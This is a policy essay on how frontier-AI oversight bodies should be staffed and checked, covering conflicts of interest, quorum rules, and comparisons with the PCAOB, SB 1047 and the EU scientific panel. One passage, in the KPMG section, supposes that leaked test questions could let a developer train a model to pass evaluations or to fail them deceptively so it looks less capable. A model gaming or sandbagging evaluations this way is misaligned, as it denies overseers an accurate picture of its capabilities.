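Every member would also need a security clearance. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* describes clearances as something some members may need, but under the bill any member who is refused one must leave the board. The rule makes sense because the Director of National Intelligence would have to give the board relevant information about cyber threats, some of it secret. But the government normally gives clearances only to American citizens, and many leading AI researchers are not. The rule would therefore shrink the supply of experts both inside and outside the companies.

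The board could meet in private when the Commerce Secretary determined that the discussion involved classified information, security weaknesses, threat information, proprietary business information or other material exempt from public disclosure. A developer's unpublished test results would usually count as proprietary. The public might therefore never learn what a member argued for, even if the member's disclosures showed which company employed them.

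### How the board would affect which models the law reaches

Some of the board's work would be to write guidance on best practices for cybersecurity, for the risk that a developer's own staff misuse its models, and for model cards, which are documents that give technical details of a model. The board would also recommend how much money and other resources developers should put into safety research, so affiliated members would be advising on their own employers' budgets. The argument about cooperation is strongest here because developers would be free to ignore all of this guidance.

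The board's other, more important duty would be to develop the technical evaluations that determine which capabilities count as "high levels of performance" at seriously dangerous tasks. The bill covers models that reach those levels. Suppose the board used a simulated ten-stage attack on a power company. If it set the high level at three completed stages, a model that could complete four would be a frontier model under the law, and its developer would have to register it with NIST and give the NSA access at least 21 days before release. If the board set the level at six stages, the law would not cover the same model, and its developer would have no obligations under it.

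The bill does not make the board's findings binding. A developer could contest the need to register, and the director of NIST would decide whether to refer a suspected violation to the Attorney General. But the director would have little besides the board's findings to go on, and a developer whose model fell just under the board's threshold would cite that in its defense. The board could therefore have a great deal of influence over who is regulated. King & Spalding also write that Warner's proposals would create the first federal mandate for access to frontier models before release.

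The threshold would decide which developers have to show their models to the government, but not whether they may sell them. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) says the bill would mandate government testing, which slightly overstates the text. Developers would have to give the NSA access to their models, and the NSA would then offer voluntary security guidance. The NSA could not block a release based on the results. A developer that failed to provide access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million over a year. The Attorney General would first have to give it seven days to withdraw the model and let the NSA see it.

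The bill's timetable doesn't fit the board's role very well. The duty to give access would take effect on enactment, and NIST would have to open the registry within 90 days. The board would have 120 days just to hold its first meeting and adopt bylaws. For at least some months, developers would have to work out for themselves whether their models were dangerous enough to be covered. Congress could avoid this by delaying the duty until the board had published its first evaluations.

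Warner's bill also doesn't let the board demand documents or examine models itself. The models would go to the NSA, which might not share its findings. Markey's board, by comparison, could subpoena witnesses. Warner's would depend heavily on what its members already knew. That makes affiliated members more valuable, but also makes their claims harder to check.

### A hypothetical vote

The board would decide by a majority of the members present and voting. The bill leaves the quorum, the minimum number who must attend, to bylaws the members would write.

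Suppose a board has 15 members, 5 of them affiliated with developers, and a quorum of 8. Affiliated members hold only a third of the seats, but if all 5 attend a meeting of just 8 members, they can carry a vote 5 to 3. With a cap of 3 affiliated members, they would have at most 3 of the 8 votes at such a meeting and would need to persuade others to win.

This would be unlikely by chance. If 8 of the 15 members turned up at random, all 5 affiliated members would be among them less than 2% of the time (120 of 6,435 combinations). The five would also have to agree, and their employers compete. But attendance is not random, because a company can pay an employee to prepare for every meeting, whereas academics have classes to teach and officials have other jobs. Affiliated members would also be most likely to attend, and to agree, when a vote affected all their employers in the same way, such as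 a vote on where to set the threshold.

A single poorly attended meeting could also have lasting effects. Under the bill, a majority of a quorum elects the chair for two years, so 5 votes would be enough in this example. That chair would nominate replacements for members who left early. Those 5 votes wouldn't be enough to approve the nominees, though, if "a majority vote of the members" means a majority of all 15. The bill doesn't set a quorum for the first meeting, at which the members would write the quorum rule.

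Congress could prevent a 5–3 vote by changing the number of affiliated members, the quorum or the number of votes needed. The table shows what affiliated members could do on their own under different rules, if everyone present votes and attendance favors them as much as the quorum allows.

| Rules for a hypothetical board of 15 | Carry a vote? | Block a vote? | Prevent a meeting by staying away? |
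| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 affiliated, quorum of 8 | Yes, 5–3 | Yes | No |
| 3 affiliated, quorum of 8 | No, 3–5 | No | No |
| 4 affiliated, quorum of 8 | No, 4–4 | Yes, with a tie | No |
| 5 affiliated, quorum of 10 | No, 5–5 | Yes, with a tie | No |
| 5 affiliated, quorum of 11 | No, 5–6 | No | Yes |
| 5 affiliated, quorum of 8, and 8 votes needed to pass anything | No | Yes | No |

A higher quorum is a poor substitute for a cap on affiliated members. A quorum of 11 would stop 5 affiliated members from winning on their own, but if all 5 were absent, only 10 members would be left and the board could not meet. A cap of 3 avoids both problems, but the bill counts only members who vote, so the affiliated members could still win 3 to 2 if three of the five unaffiliated members at a small meeting abstained. Congress could address that by also requiring a minimum number of votes in favor.

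Congress could also reserve seats by specifying in the statute how many members come from each field. A cap limits how many affiliated members the Secretary may appoint, but it doesn't determine who fills the other seats. Reserved seats would ensure that the board had, say, an expert in biological weapons and someone from outside the industry who builds tests. But they are harder to change, and Congress might choose the wrong fields for the risks of 2030.

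None of these rules would stop affiliated members from persuading the rest of the board. At a full meeting of 15, the 5 affiliated members would need only 3 of the other 10 to win a vote. If affiliated members were capped at 3, they would need 5 of the other 12. A cap will not help much if the unaffiliated members cannot check what those members tell them.

### When a member would have to step aside

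Warner's bill relies on recusal, which means that members withdraw from matters in which they have a conflict of interest. The board would write and enforce its own conflict policy, subject to some minimum terms in the U.S. Senate text. Members would have to publicly disclose their relevant financial and employment ties and report even the appearance of a conflict. They could not take part in deliberations or votes from which they or their employers would "directly and materially benefit". A member who broke the policy would have to leave the board, but the bill does not specify who would decide whether a member had broken it.

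Recusal would work well enough if the board were discussing a single company's model. An OpenAI employee would have to leave the room while the other members considered whether a new OpenAI model met the threshold.

It might not work for a general rule. Return to the simulated attack on a power company, and suppose the board is voting on whether to set the level at three stages or six. At six, none of the largest developers' next models would be covered, and each company would avoid the registration and the 21-day wait. A delay of three weeks can be expensive, so the benefit is probably material. Whether it is direct is much less clear. An affiliated member could argue that the board only recommends a threshold, that NIST applies it, and that every developer gains equally. The bill does not define "directly", and the people who would interpret it are the board members themselves. If they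 accepted this argument, all five affiliated members could vote on a rule that would save all of their employers money. (Federal conflict-of-interest law may also apply to some members, with its own tests for general rules.)

A strict reading causes a different problem. If a favorable general rule counts as a direct benefit, the affiliated members would have to withdraw from both the deliberations and the vote on the board's most important decisions, because the bill covers both. The board would lose its experts' advice on the questions they were best placed to answer, and there would be little reason to have given them seats. I doubt a board would choose this reading for itself, but it may be the more natural one.

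For general rules, the bill could let members affiliated with developers explain the technical questions in an open session and then require them to leave before the vote. But they would then be roughly witnesses, and a board can hear witnesses without appointing them.

Recusal rules might also fail to cover a vote that hurts a competitor. An engineer might favor a test that a rival's next model was likely to trigger but their employer's model would probably avoid. The employer would benefit, but only because the rival's release was delayed. Seating experts from several companies might make this easier to spot, since the rival's expert would be there to object.

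### Two earlier boards

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed the Department of Homeland Security to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. The board would advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power, water and transport. In April 2024, Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas announced its 22 members, including 13 chief executives. The executives included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company Alphabet, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and the heads of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum. Civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials also joined.

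Critics objected that the board gave the companies selling AI a large say in how the government would handle its risks. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the industry, thought comparing it to foxes guarding a henhouse was an understatement. Mayorkas replied that the executives understood that the board's mission was not business development. He had also left out social media companies on purpose, so Meta had no seat.

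In November 2024, the department published a voluntary framework that it had developed with the board. The framework recommended that AI developers evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessments of models that posed greater risks to infrastructure. It also made recommendations for cloud companies, infrastructure operators, civil society and governments. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published policies for evaluating dangerous capabilities, so that part probably meant little change for them. But the framework also covered many companies with no such policy, and nobody knows what a board without the executives would have recommended. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the department ended the memberships of its advisory committees, including the board, which had lasted less than nine months.

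That is too short a record to show whether the critics were right, but it does show a tension between two reasons for seating developers, their knowledge and their companies' cooperation. If a board wants knowledge of the newest models, it should appoint the engineers who test them. A chief executive is likely to know less about a particular test, but can promise that the company will follow the board's advice. Warner's bill calls for "leading technical experts", which fits the first reason better than the second. An engineer might agree to a recommendation that their employer then ignored.

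California lawmakers tried a different approach in SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models that they passed in August 2024. It would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models within a state agency. The governor would have appointed five members, with the state Senate's approval:

- one from the open-source community, whose developers publish their models for others to use and modify
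- one from the AI industry
- an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- an expert in AI safety
- an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure

The speaker of the state Assembly would have appointed two academics with AI expertise, and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed the last two members, whose fields the bill did not specify.

This board would have had more formal power than Warner's. SB 1047 initially defined covered models by their training compute and cost, and the state agency would have updated that definition every year from 2027. Each update would have needed the board's approval to take effect. But the industry could not have controlled the result through its reserved seat, because even at a meeting of only five members, its representative would have had one vote in five.

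Critics of SB 1047 objected mainly to legal liability, the burden on open-source developers and the powers of a new regulator, and much less to who would sit on the board. In July 2024, Anthropic asked lawmakers to remove a separate Frontier Model Division from the bill. The sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, removed it the next month but kept the board and enlarged it from five members to nine. A larger board could cover more fields, which partly answers the complaint that political appointees would not understand the technology. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost and could miss smaller ones used in risky settings, so we can learn little about the board's design from his reasons.

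SB 1047 also barred board members from having a financial interest in any company the board would regulate. Employees of the largest developers receive a salary and usually own shares, so they could hardly have met that condition. The industry's seat would probably have gone to someone from a smaller company, or to a former employee of a large one who had sold their shares.

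## The case for a board closed to the industry

SB 1047's rule points towards a board on which nobody with a current tie to a developer may vote. Supporters of this design think a board can learn what the developers' engineers know without giving those engineers seats.

### Why a vote is different from advice

A board can call an engineer as a witness to explain, for example, why a simulated attack on a power company is a poor measure of danger. Members can question the claim, and an engineer from a rival company or a university can contradict it the same day. A year later, the board can compare the testimony with what the model actually did.

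After witnesses testify, board members decide which of them to believe and then vote. If an industry engineer would say the same things as a witness or as a member, the board learns nothing extra by giving the engineer a seat, and it gives up some control over the decision. Some engineers might speak more freely as colleagues than as witnesses, but a board can hear secret or proprietary material in closed sessions.

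Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. Suppose an engineer on the board owns $3 million of shares in a developer, and a vote on a threshold could raise the company's value by 2%. A favorable result could earn the engineer $60,000, whether or not the shares are listed in a public register. After disclosure, the other members know to discount the engineer's arguments, but not by how much, and the engineer's vote still counts in full.

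The public may also distrust a board that includes industry employees. Suppose the board finds that a model is below the threshold, and six months later criminals use the model to shut down a hospital network. Reporters will look up who voted, and if an employee of the developer was in the majority, few people will accept that the board made an honest mistake, even if it did. A rival company would be just as suspicious if that employee took part in a decision against its model.

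Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan make a legal version of this argument about a European panel in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), published by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, an advocacy group. They warn that AI companies will successfully challenge decisions if the panel is not objectively impartial. They say this happened in a March 2024 pharmaceuticals case. On this view, a member's conflict of interest could get a decision overturned even if it was right on the merits.

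All of these arguments assume that employees tend to favor their employers, but some employees don't. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a bill to freeze development of the most advanced AI systems. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). A closed board would exclude them too. Still, a company would be unlikely to nominate these employees, and any who got a seat anyway would depend on the company for their salary while voting against its interests.

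### Who has called for it

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley set out an early version in September 2023, two years before their testing bill. Their one-page framework, published by Blumenthal's office, would have required companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body. To get a license, a developer would have had to manage its risks, test models before release, control how it handled data and report incidents. The body could have audited companies that sought licenses and would have had to follow "strong conflict of interest rules to mitigate capture and revolving door concerns".

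That rule applied to "personnel", so it would have covered the body's staff as well as its leaders. But the senators did not say which ties would disqualify someone, or for how long. According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, the senators' later bill dropped the new body and gave the testing to the Energy Department.

On September 16, 2026, a coalition that included Public Citizen, Common Cause, Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders asking that the government set binding safety standards, because AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The coalition also asked for mandatory independent audits. Its letter doesn't mention board seats, but a board on which developers' employees voted on standards would be hard to reconcile with it.

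Other proposals from 2026 share this distrust of the companies but differ on the institution:

- Emma Hatheway objected in May to a White House plan for a working group of executives and officials. Her article, Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that a group designed together with the companies under review would not be independent enough.
- Stavros Gadinis wants independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls (Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*).
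- Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called in October for enforceable federal standards and continuous independent testing, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Sen. Cantwell Unveils Six-Point Plan to Govern Frontier AI*.
- The Sanders–Casar bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and require companies to give it full access to their systems, staff and facilities.

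Sanders and Casar's access rule is a direct answer to the main argument for industry seats, because an overseer that can question any engineer at a company has less need to appoint engineers from the industry.

Most advocates of an independent board have not said which ties to the industry should disqualify a member, but Congress has written such rules before, for accountants.

### The accounting board

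The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. It is the closest working model for a closed AI board because Congress faced a similar problem when creating the PCAOB. Few people outside the accounting profession understood auditing well enough to oversee it, and most of the experts worked for a handful of large firms.

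Until 2002, the auditing profession largely regulated itself. Firms reviewed each other's work, and the profession funded the Public Oversight Board, which oversaw the reviews. In 2000, the board wanted to check whether the large firms were obeying the rules on auditors' independence, but the profession's representatives refused to pay for the checks.

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million for other work, so it had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. Around the time of the collapse, the rival firm Deloitte completed a peer review of Andersen and gave it a clean report. In June 2002, another Andersen client, the telephone company WorldCom, admitted that it had misstated its accounts by billions of dollars. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the next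 month, which took oversight of public company audits away from the profession.

The new board works like this:

1. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, appoints five members to staggered five-year terms. It first consults the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury Secretary. The SEC also approves the board's rules, standards and budget, according to the PCAOB.
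2. Exactly two of the five must be, or have been, certified public accountants. The other three must never have been.
3. If one of the two accountants is the chair, he or she must not have practiced for at least five years before joining the board.
4. All five work full time and may not have any other job or business.
5. No member may share in an accounting firm's profits or take payments from one. The text in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7211* makes an exception for certain fixed payments, which lets a retired partner keep a pension.
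6. Most of the money comes from a fee on listed companies, in proportion to their market value. Brokers and dealers pay a smaller share.

*Regulation 101* (2021), an explainer from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors, states that the PCAOB is "not a self-regulatory organization".

The rule on accountants reserves two seats for them and allows them no more. This ensures that someone on the board knows the work, but the two accountants cannot win a vote by themselves at a full meeting. Congress could not copy the rule exactly for AI, because AI engineers have no equivalent license. It would have to define the two seats by employment, for example as seats for people who have worked for a large developer in the past ten years.

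The pension exception would be harder to copy. A fixed pension does not grow when the firm does well, so a retired partner gains little by helping a former employer. A former AI engineer is more likely to own shares, which gain value when the company does well. To get the same protection, Congress would have to make new members sell their shares. That could be difficult if the company isn't publicly traded, because members may have to wait for it to arrange a sale.

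The fee solves the problem that the Public Oversight Board had in 2000. Accounting firms can't cut off the PCAOB's money if they dislike an inspection, and the listed companies that provide most of that money are required by law to pay. An AI board could not spread the cost so widely, because the obvious payers are the few developers it would oversee. If a board cost $50 million a year and one company had half of the industry's revenue, that company might pay $25 million. This would be tolerable if the law fixed the formula and someone other than the developers set the total, but much worse if the developers could negotiate over either.

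### The KPMG leak

The PCAOB inspects a sample of each large firm's audits and keeps its choices secret until shortly before the inspectors arrive. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had been doing badly in these inspections. In 2015, it hired a PCAOB official who had worked on them, and he took confidential documents with him, including a list of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG then hired another PCAOB inspector, who had been passing him information while still at the board. A PCAOB employee who also hoped for a job at KPMG gave the pair the lists for 2016 and 2017.

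People at KPMG used the lists to recheck some of the audits and revise the paperwork before the inspectors could see it. In early 2017, a KPMG partner reported the scheme inside the firm, and KPMG told the authorities. Federal prosecutors charged six people in January 2018. In 2019, KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its auditors on training exams.

No PCAOB board member took part in the leak. The strict rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act apply to the five board members, but the leak came from the staff, who had trained at accounting firms and could expect to return to one. The act requires the PCAOB to bar former staff from representing clients before it for up to a year, but the bar doesn't stop them from taking a job at a firm.

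KPMG deceived the PCAOB but didn't change the PCAOB's policy, so this wasn't quite regulatory capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. But the case shows that a board closed to the industry can still leak secrets to it. An AI board would have similar secrets, such as the questions in an unpublished test. A developer that obtained them could train its model to pass, or to fail in a way that looked like a lack of ability. The board could rotate its tests and tell each staff member only about some of them. It could also make its senior testers wait before joining a developer, though that might make them harder to recruit.

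Opponents of a closed board can fairly say that its members would still rely on staff trained by the industry. But the leak of PCAOB inspection plans to KPMG hardly supports giving the industry seats, since a KPMG partner with a vote on the PCAOB might have seen those plans without a leak.

The rules that keep accounting firms at a distance from the PCAOB did little to protect it from the politicians above it. In May 2025, the House voted to abolish the board and move its work into the SEC, as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian found that it broke the rules for budget bills. In July, the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. Another member, Anthony Thompson, served until February 2026, according to the PCAOB's *Former Chairs and Board Members*. The PCAOB is still operating,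 and in late October it announced a November 3 meeting on changes to one of its auditing standards.

### Europe's scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of outside experts to support the AI Office, the European Commission unit that enforces the act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members with renewable two-year terms.

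The Commission chose the panel's members after a public call for applicants. Candidates needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of the listed fields, which included cyberattacks and the measurement of training compute. National governments had insisted that each EU country have at least one member, if a suitable person applied, and no more than three. Kai Zenner, who advises a German member of the European Parliament, doubted that this was realistic for countries as small as Malta or Cyprus (Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*). At most a fifth of the members could come from outside the EU and its close partners in the European Economic Area, and the final list has 11 such members, one below the limit.

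Most of the panel's members work in universities. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, belongs to a research center at the University of Cambridge, and four other panel members belong or once belonged to the same center.

#### What "independent" means in Europe

The regulation bars an expert from being employed by an AI provider or having a contractual relationship with one. Its qualification, "which could affect their independence", might have allowed harmless contracts, but the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) omitted it and applied the bar from the day a candidate applied. An engineer at an AI developer would therefore have had to resign before applying.

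For other ties, the Commission asks candidates to declare:

- jobs, consulting and unpaid posts in the past five years
- support for their research, or for the institution where they do it, in the past five years
- shares worth more than €10,000 in one company, or 5% of its votes
- patents and other rights that the panel's work might affect
- relevant interests of a spouse, parent or child

A declared interest does not automatically disqualify a candidate. Officials decide whether it amounts to a conflict, and they can reject the candidate or exclude them from certain meetings, drafting work or votes. The Commission publishes members' declarations. The EU bars employees and contractors outright but relies on disclosure and recusal for everyone else, so someone with a large stake in OpenAI could in principle be a member.

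ICCL had asked for more. Its letter quotes David Michaels, a former head of the American workplace safety agency, who wrote that "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." But Article 68 of the act, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent" potential conflicts. ICCL suggested that experts with conflicts could join a separate advisory forum, and the EU does have one, with 174 members from academia, civil society and industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The panel can also hear from companies and other outsiders, without giving them a vote, if at least three members request a hearing. The Commission must then publish who took part and what the panel concluded.

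#### What the panel can do

The panel's strongest power is to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a model that may pose a serious risk across the EU. This takes a majority of the panel's members, so if all 60 count, 31 must agree. That makes it harder for a few people to carry a poorly attended meeting, as they could on Warner's board. (The panel may also adopt a "silence procedure", in which members who do not object usually count as agreeing.)

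Once the AI Office has all the information it needs, it has two weeks to decide whether to act. It can ask the developer for documents, evaluate the model, demand changes, or close the alert without acting.

The panel can't demand documents itself. A member who leads a task can ask the AI Office to request them if at least a third of the panel, which would be 20 members, approves. The AI Office may refuse if it thinks the request is unnecessary or too broad, and only the lead member and the two colleagues on the task may see the documents it obtains.

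The panel started late. In July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for a year, starting that August, because the AI Office would not have full powers until August 2026 (Bertuzzi, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, 2025). But the Commission was still taking applications until mid-September and did not announce the members until June 1, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so there was no panel for ten of those twelve months. The national quotas, the hundreds of applicants and the checks on conflicts may all have contributed, and there is no good way to tell how much of the delay came from the independence rules.

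On October 9, 2026, the panel held a special meeting on cases where developers lost control of their models, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement. The European Commission's page about the panel, updated on November 5, mentions no alert. It is too early to say whether the members' independence has changed any decision.

### Who counts as independent

A rule barring developers' employees is fairly easy to write, but many academics and nonprofit researchers have weaker ties to the same companies. Congress might have few people left to appoint if it barred every tie, but the industry could still have a good deal of influence over the board if only employment were barred.

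Shares are the easiest of these ties to deal with, because a new member can often sell them. The rule would need to exempt broad investment funds, or it would exclude almost anyone whose retirement account holds Alphabet or Microsoft.

Research money is a harder problem. ICCL's letter cites a 2021 paper by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla on computer science professors at four leading North American universities. Of the professors whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies. Many of these grants had nothing to do with frontier AI, and some of the companies don't train frontier models. But a board member with such a grant might still hesitate to vote against the company that could renew it.

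Companies also give researchers credits for computing power. A professor can't use $200,000 of Google cloud credits for personal expenses, but may have to cancel a project if Google stops providing them. Hatheway argues that this dependence affects which questions academics ask.

Nonprofit evaluators have a similar problem. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, has said that it takes no payment from developers for evaluating their models, but it has used free access and computing credits from them. It could not test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. METR researcher Hjalmar Wijk and Apollo Research co-founder Marius Hobbhahn both sit on the EU panel. Apollo has tested OpenAI's models before release. The EU bar applies to an expert's own job and contracts, so an organization's dealings with a developer do not necessarily disqualify its staff.

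An eligibility rule can't do much about evaluators' dependence on developers, because anyone who tests an unreleased model needs access to it. Congress could reduce that dependence by giving approved evaluators a legal right to test the models. A developer could then no longer punish an evaluator for an unwelcome report by denying it access to the next model.

Ties to the industry can be very indirect. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round. His institute signed the September letter asking Congress not to let AI companies set the rules, so the investment can't simply have made it an ally of the industry. A rule strict enough to exclude the institute's staff would keep some of the industry's harshest critics off the board.

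A board closed to the industry still has to decide how long former employees should wait before joining. Five years may be reasonable for an accountant, because auditing changes slowly. Under a five-year rule, someone joining an AI board in December 2026 would have had to leave the industry by December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic was less than a year old in December 2021, so the rule would exclude nearly everyone who has ever worked there. It would also have kept two well-qualified former OpenAI employees off the EU panel: Miles Brundage, who left in October 2024, and Jacob Hilton, a former researcher.

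The table compares the main places to draw the line, taking each rule on its own.

| If Congress barred | It would exclude | It would still allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who work for a developer or have a contract with one | A developer's engineers; a professor who consults for one | A former employee who still owns shares |
| People who own developers' shares, apart from broad funds | Most current employees; former employees who have not sold | A professor with a Google grant |
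| People who received research money or computing credits from a developer in the past two years | Many machine-learning professors | A professor whose colleagues receive such money |
| People whose employer received such money or credits | Probably most researchers at large universities; staff of many nonprofit evaluators | Government scientists; staff of nonprofits that refuse the money |
| People who worked for a developer in the past five years | Nearly everyone who has worked at Anthropic | A professor who has had industry grants for 20 years |

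The last row shows why a long waiting period is a crude test. It would exclude an engineer who resigned two years ago, sold every share and criticized the company in public, but allow a professor who depends on that company for next year's budget.

ICCL and Zenner disagree about how much conflict of interest to tolerate. ICCL wrote in a letter that the Commission would not find it difficult to fill an excellent panel with people who had no conflicts. But the letter also quotes Jonathan Kanter, then the head of antitrust at the US Justice Department, who said that in many fields a "truly neutral academic expert" was increasingly rare. Both claims could be true only if the rare neutral experts were excellent and willing to serve.

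Zenner thinks the best experts often have research grants from companies or contracts to test their models. He finds this acceptable as long as enough members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group. His standard works for a vote of all 60 members but less well for the panel's daily business, because the Commission can give a task to just three people. If two of them have grants from the company in question, the neutrality of the other 57 members doesn't help much. The regulation requires the Commission to consider conflicts when it assigns tasks, so much depends on how carefully officials do that.

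Congress could set stricter rules for a small board than for a panel of 60. If the board had five full-time members, like the PCAOB, Congress would need only three people who had never worked for a developer and two who had left one, perhaps a year or two earlier. It could require all five to sell their shares, and to give up industry grants and credits while they served. The board would need a much larger staff to run the tests, and many of the best candidates would come from the developers and might want to go back. Congress would have to write rules for the staff too, including a waiting period before they could join a company whose models they had tested.

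## The case for doing without a board

If a closed board would need a large expert staff anyway, Congress could put one official in charge of that staff instead of a board. Some lawmakers prefer this. Others would have the government license private firms to check the developers. Skeptics of both plans expect any elaborate scheme to protect the companies already ahead.

### One official in charge

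A single official is easier to hold responsible than a board. Suppose a board votes 3–2 that a model is safe enough, and the model then contributes to a disaster. Each member of the majority can blame the other two. If one official had made the decision, Congress would know whom to question and the president whom to replace.

A single official can also act faster than a board. Five commissioners ran the Nuclear Regulatory Commission during the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter set up to investigate the accident, recommended replacing them with a single administrator. Carter kept the five commissioners, but in 1980 he gave the chair the power to act alone in an emergency. An AI board could work the same way, with members voting on tests and thresholds and the chair able to suspend a model without a vote in an emergency. The need for speed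 is therefore a weak argument against having a board.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no board. Under its July text, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, license private assessors and receive incident reports. The Commerce Secretary would make the appointment. Under secretaries normally need Senate confirmation, but the bill doesn't require it for this one. It also sets no term or qualifications, and it adds no conflict-of-interest rules to those that already apply to federal officials.

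The strongest power would belong to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The procedure would work like this:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination of the risk. The developer gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
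2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and lasts for up to 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, and has to justify the order.
4. The Secretary may then issue a final order for 90 days, with written reasons, and may renew it after making a new finding.

Before a final order followed, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. One person could thus take a company's main product off the market for six weeks. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), no other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds. The bill's text also applies that limit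 to the president.

The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. This weakens the argument about accountability, because each could blame the other if a suspension went wrong. The Under Secretary would know the most about the model, but the Secretary would make the decision while also running the rest of the Commerce Department.

It may also be easier to capture one official than a board, because a developer would have to persuade only one person, or help get only one person appointed. Recusal is also harder with a single official. If a member of a five-member board owns shares in Anthropic, the other four can decide a case about Anthropic, but an Under Secretary with the same shares would have to hand the case to a deputy or to the Secretary. But Congress could avoid most of these recusals by requiring the Under Secretary to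 sell all shares in AI developers before taking office, which is simpler than checking the finances of 15 board members.

The new office would also need money. The June draft of the bill authorized $100 million a year for three years and included special authority to pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. The July bill has neither provision, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out, and it creates the Under Secretary's position only in a definition. Congress could still provide the money separately. If it didn't, the Under Secretary would have little choice but to rely on the private assessors.

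#### Trahan's revision and two other plans

Trahan's November revision would replace the Under Secretary with an assistant secretary who would need Senate confirmation. At the hearing, senators could publicly question the nominee about shares, past employers and job offers. Since Trump would choose the nominee and Democrats will hold the Senate from January, neither party could easily fill the job alone. But the job could also stay empty for a long time, which would suit a developer that wanted no overseer.

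The assistant secretary could also order a developer to correct a problem. The July bill is weak on this point. After a critical assessment, a developer would have to describe what it had done or planned to do, and the assessor would give an opinion on whether that was enough. The developer would have to send a negative opinion to the Under Secretary, but the bill has no penalty for leaving the problem unfixed after that. The Under Secretary could perhaps issue a regulation requiring developers to fix such problems. Otherwise, the government would have to wait until the risk was imminent and use an emergency order.

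Trahan released a section-by-section summary of her changes on November 19 but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Much will depend on the wording, including how quickly a developer could challenge an order to correct a problem.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has proposed mandatory government review. Such a review doesn't require a board, because agency staff can do the testing and one official can approve the result. But it would probably need many more government testers than the FRONTIER Act, which leaves most of the checking to private firms.

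Rep. Sara Jacobs' office published another plan on the same day as Trahan's summary, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs and Don Beyer are Democrats from California and Virginia, and Celeste Maloy is a Republican from Utah. Their SAFE AI Act is still an outline, so they can change who would run the scheme before introducing a bill.

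### Licensed private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would give much of the work to independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to judge whether a developer manages catastrophic risk adequately.

The best argument for licensing verifiers to test models is that the government would need less expertise. It would need to tell good verifiers from bad ones, but it wouldn't need staff who can find a hidden weakness in a model. Verifiers could also try different methods and change them faster than an agency can change a regulation. If one verifier became too friendly with a developer, the government could revoke its license without rebuilding the whole system.

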